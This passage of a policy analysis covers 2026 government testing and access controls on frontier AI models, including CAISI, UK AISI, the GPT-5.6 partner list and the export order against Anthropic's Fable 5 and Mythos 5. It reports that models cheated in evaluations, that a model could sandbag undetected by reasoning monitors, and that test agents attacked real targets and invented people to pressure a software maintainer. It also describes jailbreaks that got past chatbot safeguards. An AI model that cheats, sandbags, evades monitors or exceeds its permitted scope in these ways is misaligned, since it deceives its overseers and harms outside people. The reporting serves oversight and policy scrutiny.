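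Ten attempts is also a small sample. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 10 to 60 per cent. The puzzle scores vary too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports UK AISI figures in which GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos Preview had scored a few points higher in April. The older GPT-5.4 solved 52.4 per cent. Testers can say with some confidence that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 belong to a new class of hacking ability, but not which is better.

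### What a few weeks of testing can miss

A success in these tests is strong evidence that a model can take over a network, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Within about a month of the April report, Anthropic gave UK AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes six successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones and three in ten on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. By the summer, four closed models sold to the public had finished The Last Ones.

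Even an unchanged model can turn out to be more capable than its reviewers thought. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A customer with a larger budget, or with a better scaffold written six months after launch, may get results that no reviewer saw. Testers have also underestimated how quickly models improve. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, shortened that to 4.7 months in February, and then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the faster estimate as well.

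Scores can also be too high, because models cheat. In its hacking tests, UK AISI counts a model as cheating if it breaks the rules or leaves the permitted area to reach the answer, for instance by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the computer that runs the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, describes how testers used another AI model to search the records of these tests and found that every model they examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. Asking the models afterwards did not help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a score. The institute warned that pressure to move fast could make such checks difficult, and Executive Order 14409 gives the US government at most 30 days.

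A model might also do worse on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported that when it told GPT-6 Astra to underperform without being noticed, the model could do so undetected by monitors that read its written reasoning. This is not evidence that Astra has done so unprompted, and OpenAI found the model better behaved overall than its predecessor. But a capability test works only if the model tries, and for the strongest models, testers can no longer confirm that just by reading the reasoning.

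Testing can itself do harm. On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of their testing systems through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The institute explained in its *Incident Report* (2026) that its testers had set seven models a hacking challenge 122 times, with the classifiers off and with internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm and shut everything down within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting since 25 July.

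The testers were partly to blame. They had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. Yet some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. The episode also matters for judging review before release, because Anthropic and OpenAI had released both models weeks earlier. GPT-6 Astra is a similar case. At launch, OpenAI said it was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, 25 days later, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two organisations used different tests, so both may be right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

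Safeguards are hardest to judge in advance, because any user can attack them for as long as the product is on sale. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the results of a covert test of the four most-used chatbot platforms. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), all four refused at first. Investigators then used jailbreaks, and each platform produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. The GAO judged the plans viable.

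The GAO tested ordinary consumer versions from the spring of 2026, some of them well below the frontier, so its results don't show that a pre-release review had failed. A plan is also not the same as an attack. But a reviewer who records that a model refuses a dangerous request learns little about what it will do for someone who spends an afternoon trying to get around the refusal. CAISI's test with the best of 30 public jailbreaks measures this better, though it can't include jailbreaks that people invent after launch.

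### CAISI's money, leaders and publications

Longer budgets, better scaffolds and people to read transcripts all cost money, and CAISI has little. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer also counted this year's half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings CAISI's budget to about $15 million. It put the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year, and it has more than three times the staff. CAISI's team is small, but few people doubt its quality. It includes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. In late June a House committee took up a bill that would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and establish the centre in law. A House rule on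 spending kept the sponsors from asking for more.

Money doesn't guarantee access. UK AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere under memorandums between those companies and the British government. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

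CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware reported that Chris Fall succeeded him, and Fall resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. In the autumn the administration renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Burns' removal may matter more than the vacancy, because most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for one of the few companies that build them. If a past employer disqualifies a candidate, there are very few people left to choose from.

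In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies put the new executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The halt was not complete, since the GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, but both dealt with Chinese models. By November, the Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

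Officials have a case for withholding some findings, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and results from a classified benchmark would have to stay secret. But they withhold more than these reasons require. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published joint pre-release evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI has continued to publish results for American models, along with an account of its own security failure. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House in June asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's security flaws had steered American businesses away from unsafe software.

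### Answering to the White House

The Associated Press also reported in November that officials at CAISI had recently been told to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials who asked not to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The best argument for the arrangement is that CAISI had very little influence without it. Transformer found that the centre was only peripherally involved when the government restricted the Anthropic and OpenAI models that summer. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, but a struggle among people with access to the president decided the outcome. Neither officials nor companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. Staff who answer to the White House might at least get their findings to the people who decide. Supporters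 told the Associated Press that being closer to the White House could also bring prominence and money.

The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These links probably help explain why other parts of the British government use the institute's work. The Commerce Department was not an obviously neutral home for CAISI either, because the department's main job is to promote economic growth. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department for that reason.

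Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter to keep decisions secret and at its own discretion. Burns' case makes it hard to dismiss the opposite danger, that a tester under White House direction could be pressured to be hard on Anthropic as easily as to be soft on its rivals.

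CAISI could also have served as a check on the NSA. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. Senator Budd wanted the two agencies to work together, which would give the NSA a second opinion from people it doesn't employ. That opinion is less useful if both agencies follow the same few people in the White House.

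The informality of the transfer is a separate problem because it may leave no record that a court or a congressional committee could examine. A formal transfer would leave an order stating who directs the centre and what they may ask of it. UK AISI's closeness to ministers is easier to accept because anyone can read its results and compare them with what the government then does. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a CAISI finding, but the centre no longer publishes, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if the White House did.

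## Approving early customers: GPT-5.6 and the trusted-partner lists

CAISI can report what a model does but has no authority over who may use it. In June 2026 the White House began to influence who could use new models directly, starting with GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI had finished and wanted to sell. For 13 days OpenAI offered them only to about 20 customers, whose names it had given to the government.

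### The GPT-5.6 hold

OpenAI had kept officials informed about GPT-5.6 since before 12 June, when an export order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. By the next day Altman had told his staff in a memo that the launch would be limited. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that the request to limit the release came from two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios wrote that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The objection to the Mythos expansion in April concerned a model that some customers were already using.

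Axios relied on one unnamed source, who denied that the administration was suddenly taking a heavier hand. The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI's own results partly support that description. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that Sol, the largest of the three models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as many tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its risk policy.

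The hold also covered the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI rated Terra's general performance about equal to that of GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy. OpenAI gave no separate reason for holding back the smaller models. All three models did better on a hacking benchmark when they had more time to reason, so there may have been a security reason to include the smaller two, but nobody argued this publicly.

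The preview opened on Friday 26 June. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean little more than sending a list. It gave Fortune more detail. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI sent names, the government gave feedback, and the list would grow the following week. They described the first customers as approved by the government. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, also described them that way, put their number at roughly 20, and noted that OpenAI had named none of them. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cited a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

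It is not public whether officials rejected any of the names on OpenAI's list. If they accepted every name, the process was close to notification, but if they rejected any, the White House was choosing a private company's customers without citing any law that let it do so.

CAISI kept testing during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Meanwhile, OpenAI's outside testers kept attacking the safeguards, and the company wanted to learn how often its filters blocked legitimate work, though 20 customers is a small sample for that. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and late that evening OpenAI announced that all three models would go on general sale on 9 July.

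### Two accounts of the same fortnight

OpenAI agreed to a limited preview and objected to the process in the same post. It said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had agreed to the preview because it considered this the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI seems to have expected a refusal to delay the release longer than the preview would.

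When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported the "green light", a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that any tests or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

This is a mostly accurate description of the June order, which had no clause obliging OpenAI to wait. But the official also said the order ruled out mandatory licensing, and the order had not stopped the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic less than two weeks before the request to OpenAI became public.

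The statement is much less convincing as a description of what happened. Lutnick had reportedly wanted the model approved, and OpenAI had reportedly sent in its customers' names for feedback. The best evidence against the statement is the 28 messages the government sent AI companies about which partners could have early access, which came to light in Protect Democracy's lawsuit. The government would have had no reason to send them if it left the scope of a release entirely to the companies.

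Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." There was a process, in which officials received names and gave feedback, but it had no published criteria and no appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Fortune that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had described officials as turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". His description fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because officials cited no legal power when they asked OpenAI to wait.

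### Why choosing customers differs from testing

A test produces information about a model. If CAISI finds that a jailbreak works, the developer can run the same attack, dispute the result or fix the flaw. Approving a partner list, by contrast, gives valuable early access to companies that take no part in the review. A hospital chain or software firm left off the list has no finding to dispute and probably doesn't know that anyone considered it.

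Companies on the list that run important software can use a model that finds flaws to repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. Early access also has commercial benefits, because a software company that gets the strongest coding model first can ship products sooner than a competitor waiting for the public launch. In the GPT-5.6 case, that lead lasted less than two weeks, which is probably too short to change many markets. By contrast, Anthropic doesn't sell Mythos models to the general public, so a customer off the list has to use a version that blocks much of the security work.

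In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a place on the trusted-partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Policy experts were troubled by the government's say in choosing partners even before the programme began, as Vigliarolo (2026) reported in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* on the day Trump signed the order.

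Control over the customer list can also outlast the tests. Testing can end once officials know what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. But the risk of a hacking tool reaching the wrong hands lasts as long as the tool is dangerous, so officials who approve customers to reduce that risk have no natural date to stop. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that CAISI had tested the company's safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was back only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its other partners at home and abroad.

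There is a decent case for letting officials choose, because they may know which power company has a foreign spy in its network, or which water utility runs software that a model has just found a way to hack. A developer knows mainly who its big customers are, and the early lists often included them. The developers' lists were also no more open than the government's. Anthropic declined to name the 150 new organisations when it widened access to Mythos Preview on 2 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

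Secrecy is a bigger problem in a government list than in a private one. A customer that Anthropic turned away could still try OpenAI, but a single government list can shut a company out of every leading American model at once. The officials who keep the list may also be regulating that company, buying from it or in a dispute with it.

### Gold Eagle, Glasswing and Daybreak

The June order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. AI models can now find flaws much faster than people can repair them, and several companies may scan the same program and report the same bug. A clearinghouse can collect the reports, check them, remove duplicates and tell maintainers what to fix first. On 14 July the administration announced that one called Gold Eagle was running. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*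 places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Makers of open-source software also take part.

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle as a way to find and patch flaws and did not mention deciding who may use a model. Three days later, CNBC reported that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews carries the full report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One person said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of "greenlighting" access, and one said future launches to selected partners would need explicit government approval of each list. A White House official repeated that the White House approves nothing.

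If the sources were right, Project Glasswing and Daybreak had lost their main function. Glasswing is Anthropic's partner programme for Mythos models, and Daybreak is OpenAI's similar group for its own cybersecurity model. Each developer had picked the members itself. CNBC concluded that the future of both programmes was in doubt. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described government approval as already required, but it summarises CNBC's article and adds no sources of its own.

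Lawyers who read the official texts interpreted GOLD EAGLE more narrowly. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes a voluntary body that has no licensing role and does not change the order's separate process for reviewing models. It also notes that companies have reason to be careful about what they submit, because at launch the law protecting businesses that share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September.

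The lawyers are probably right about Gold Eagle, and CNBC's sources are probably right about the approvals. ONCD and the science office made the request to OpenAI, and they did not need a Treasury clearinghouse to do so. Approving partners and handling software flaws are related, because the organisations with the best models will find most of the flaws that Gold Eagle handles, so a person hearing about both at once could easily have taken them for one programme. The GPT-5.6 list and the June decision on Mythos 5 also came before Gold Eagle's launch, so officials were already approving partners without it.

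Glasswing's membership shows the change most clearly. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June were in 15 countries. After the export order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that adequate safeguards were in place to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. GovCon Wire, citing The Epoch Times, which obtained the letter, noted that the Commerce Department gave neither the number of partners nor the criteria for choosing them. DW put the number at more than 100, all in the United States. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

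| Model | Date in 2026 | Who chose the early customers | Who got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Anthropic | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| Mythos Preview, wider access | 2 June | Anthropic, after a White House objection in April | About 150 more, in 15 countries |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | OpenAI, with government feedback on names | About 20, unnamed |
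| Mythos 5, after the export order | 26 June | The government authorised a set of US organisations | More than 100 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Anthropic, in coordination with the government | A set of US organisations |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Anthropic, through its own application programmes | Organisations that pass its vetting |

The last row suggests that control has moved part of the way back. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams to apply through the company's Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a separate Life Sciences programme. The security scheme also covers Mythos 5.1. Anthropic mentions no government sign-off, but a company would not advertise one on a product page, so officials may still see the names. Outsiders can at least apply, which neither Glasswing nor the White House list clearly allowed. Much less is public about what became of Daybreak.

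### The request about UK AISI

The US government soon applied the same reasoning to a foreign government's testers. On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official said Washington wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. Mint quotes the official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

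The request was about the sequence of testing, so in principle UK AISI could still examine every model. But if UK AISI counts as one of the order's "other trusted partners", its testers start when the American window closes and have only the customer preview to work in. For GPT-5.6 that would have been 13 days, and if a developer skipped the preview, the testers would have no time at all. Axios had noted in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

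The official's reason also supports a partner list for companies. Whoever gets a hacking model first can repair their own systems first, and the administration wanted Americans to be first. That makes sense for foreign companies that compete with American ones. It is weaker for an institute that looks for flaws in models and whose findings American developers have used to strengthen their safeguards. The July incident in which UK AISI's test agents attacked outside targets would have been a better reason to hesitate, but the official did not cite it. The request also put UK AISI, which still publishes its results, behind a tester that had largely stopped publishing.

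Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, launched early in September, from UK AISI, explaining that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's story, Anthropic's launch post added that it was coordinating with the government to bring in more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. Politico took this as a sign that the company was following ONCD's request. That is likely, but the date of the request is not public, and the American-only partner list would have kept the model from the British institute anyway. Anthropic declined to comment.

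In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 but wrote that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. This is consistent with the official's phrase "every new frontier model" only if American testers had finished with Astra first, which is possible, or if officials applied the policy less strictly than they described it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

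Politico's sources said the companies had to choose between holding back from one of the world's best-resourced testers and risking the White House's displeasure. Neither company was legally required to follow either government. British officials played the matter down, but the timing was awkward because Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week for the United Nations General Assembly, promoting the institute for a leading role in AI safety.

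The policy lasted a little over two weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed it. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give UK AISI early access without upsetting the administration. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in a London speech that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking.

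Narayan said he was very confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models. Asked how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had reason to be cautious, since the public had learned of the request through a leak and of its reversal from a newspaper and a British minister. Without a published American rule, ONCD can make the same request before the next launch.

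## Stopping a released model with an export order: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's requests about GPT-5.6 and UK AISI worked because the companies complied. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw a model it was already selling, and by the officials' account the company refused. The Commerce Department then used its powers over exports. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by about 10 p.m. that Friday it had switched both off for all customers worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed, loosened and then lifted the restriction in three letters, parts of which reached the press.

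### Amazon's finding and the 90-minute deadline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was fit for general sale mainly because a set of classifiers passed questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and warned that models of this class had reached a threshold where they "present significant risks". Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. However, UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

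Officials knew the launch was coming, according to two people close to Anthropic. One said that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody had objected, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports. The other told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The executive order that Trump had signed a week before the launch gave nobody the power to approve a model, so any approval was informal and easy to withdraw.

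Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what happened next. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported. The government publicly mentioned only a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon (Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

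The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true if officials raised the jailbreak in the morning and only called it a security threat in the afternoon. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks also claimed in the post, which Tom's Hardware reported, that the government had acted "reluctantly".

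Amodei spent those calls arguing that the finding was minor. Officials seem to have taken this as a refusal, and in practice it was one, because Fable 5 was still on sale when the 90 minutes ran out. Lutnick's letter arrived almost three hours later, at 5:21 p.m.

### What the letter required

According to the copy that Bloomberg saw and Business Standard quoted, Lutnick told Amodei that "until further notice" Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model. Such a licence permits a particular export to a particular recipient, and officials examine each application separately. The requirement covered every destination and any "foreign person", wherever located. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

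Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. It goes privately to one company and takes effect at once, whereas the Commerce Department usually changes export rules by publishing a regulation, which gives companies time to comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

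The Commerce Department could impose the restriction without any other department's agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, however, so several departments would have had to look at each request from Anthropic for relief.

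Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. His letter gave no evidence and did not explain why the risk had become urgent three days after launch. Anthropic learned of the jailbreak concern orally, and complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, that it had received only "verbal evidence" of one potential narrow jailbreak.

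For weeks, some officials had worried about who could use Mythos models. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic submitted for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Fortune (2026) relayed another report that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though their basis was unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised this with the company.

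If the Post was right, Amazon's report probably affected the timing of the government's action more than the decision to act. The Post's account would also explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5 in the order. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards revealed no new risk from Mythos 5, whose users already had the hacking safeguards lifted. A foreign spy service could get access to Mythos 5 only through the organisations allowed to use it.

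### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. If an American company shows controlled designs to a German engineer in its San Francisco office, the law treats this as an export to Germany. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

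A chip company can comply with this rule because it has a limited number of customers, ships to known addresses and keeps records of its employees' citizenship. Anthropic sold a service over the internet to anyone with an account, and had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rule also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Ohio. A firm that had built Fable 5 into its own product would also have had to find out the nationality of its staff and possibly of its users.

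Americans could still legally use both models, but they lost access too. The requirement had no grace period, and the company risked criminal penalties if it misjudged whether a user was allowed access. Anthropic could be sure of complying that evening only by switching off the models for everyone.

The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, which Rozenshtein thought might be counterproductive, since the company might need some of those researchers to fix the problem that worried the government. He also doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export under the export statutes. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, not only for dangerous outputs such as attack code.

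Lutnick could have issued a narrower order that required licences by organisation, so that Anthropic had to check a list of customers instead of the passports of millions of people. He did roughly that for Mythos 5 two weeks later. A narrower order would have done little to keep Fable 5 available, since it was on sale to the general public, but it could have kept Mythos 5 running for the American power companies and software maintainers that were using it to repair their systems.

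### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow. In its 12 June statement, it described a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June it gave a fuller account, adding that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That is more serious than the first statement suggested, though the company's retest supported its main point. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

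Anthropic ran that test itself, but outside experts came to similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook now at the AI security start-up Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose. According to O'Brien, he told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse it. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed by Sunday 14 June, and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber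 defenders* (2026).

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos called Mythos probably the best model for finding bugs and singled out its skill at writing working attacks. He argued that Amazon had not got Fable 5 to do what set Mythos apart, such as working through an enormous program for hours and assembling a complete attack. Amazon had got past a protection that, in his view, other models on sale lacked.

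The government had a better case for caution than it made in its letter. Comparing Fable 5's answers with those of weaker models shows how much this jailbreak exposed, but little about what the next one might. The model still had the ability to build attacks, and an investor's researchers had partly bypassed its safeguards within days of launch. UK AISI had also made some progress against them. Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". That goes well beyond the public accounts of Amazon's report, but a more modest version of his worry is reasonable. A person familiar with the government's thinking also told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

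Anthropic replied that it had designed for this by setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor bypass would unlock some of those requests but not the dangerous material. It thought all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. It also had other defences, including monitoring and a new rule that it would keep customers' data for 30 days to help it trace attacks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could launch anything, since none can rule jailbreaks out. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think is beyond current techniques.

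An administration official told Axios that other models were spared because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Mythos Preview was ahead at building attacks, though not at solving hacking puzzles, which gave officials some basis for treating Mythos separately. But that lead was not relevant to Amazon's finding, because the weaker models could do the tasks in it.

Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. No such analysis is public. The only available account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which says the centre praised both Fable 5's original safeguards and the later, improved ones. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter,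 though they may still have wanted the gap closed.

Officials may have had classified evidence that neither Stamos nor Moussouris could see. Based on public information, though, the finding justified little more than asking Anthropic to pause Fable 5 for a few days while engineers checked how far the bypass went. In hindsight, Anthropic would have done well to offer this itself, since voluntarily pausing one product over a weekend would have hurt it far less than what followed.

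### The way back

Anthropic's staff met officials online almost every day after the order. Senior technical staff had flown to Washington by Sunday 14 June and went to the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Sacks had written that the "ball is in Anthropic's court", but Stamos thought the company did not know what to do next. He contrasted the order with the grounding of an aircraft, where Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to fly again. Anthropic had no written standard to meet. The letter explained how to apply for licences, but getting one for each recipient was unworkable for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

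On 18 June Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) released a letter to Lutnick in which four House members from both parties asked for the technical evidence and the criteria for lifting the requirement, both of which Anthropic lacked. They also asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard and who in the administration could decide to restore access. They requested a reply by 26 June.

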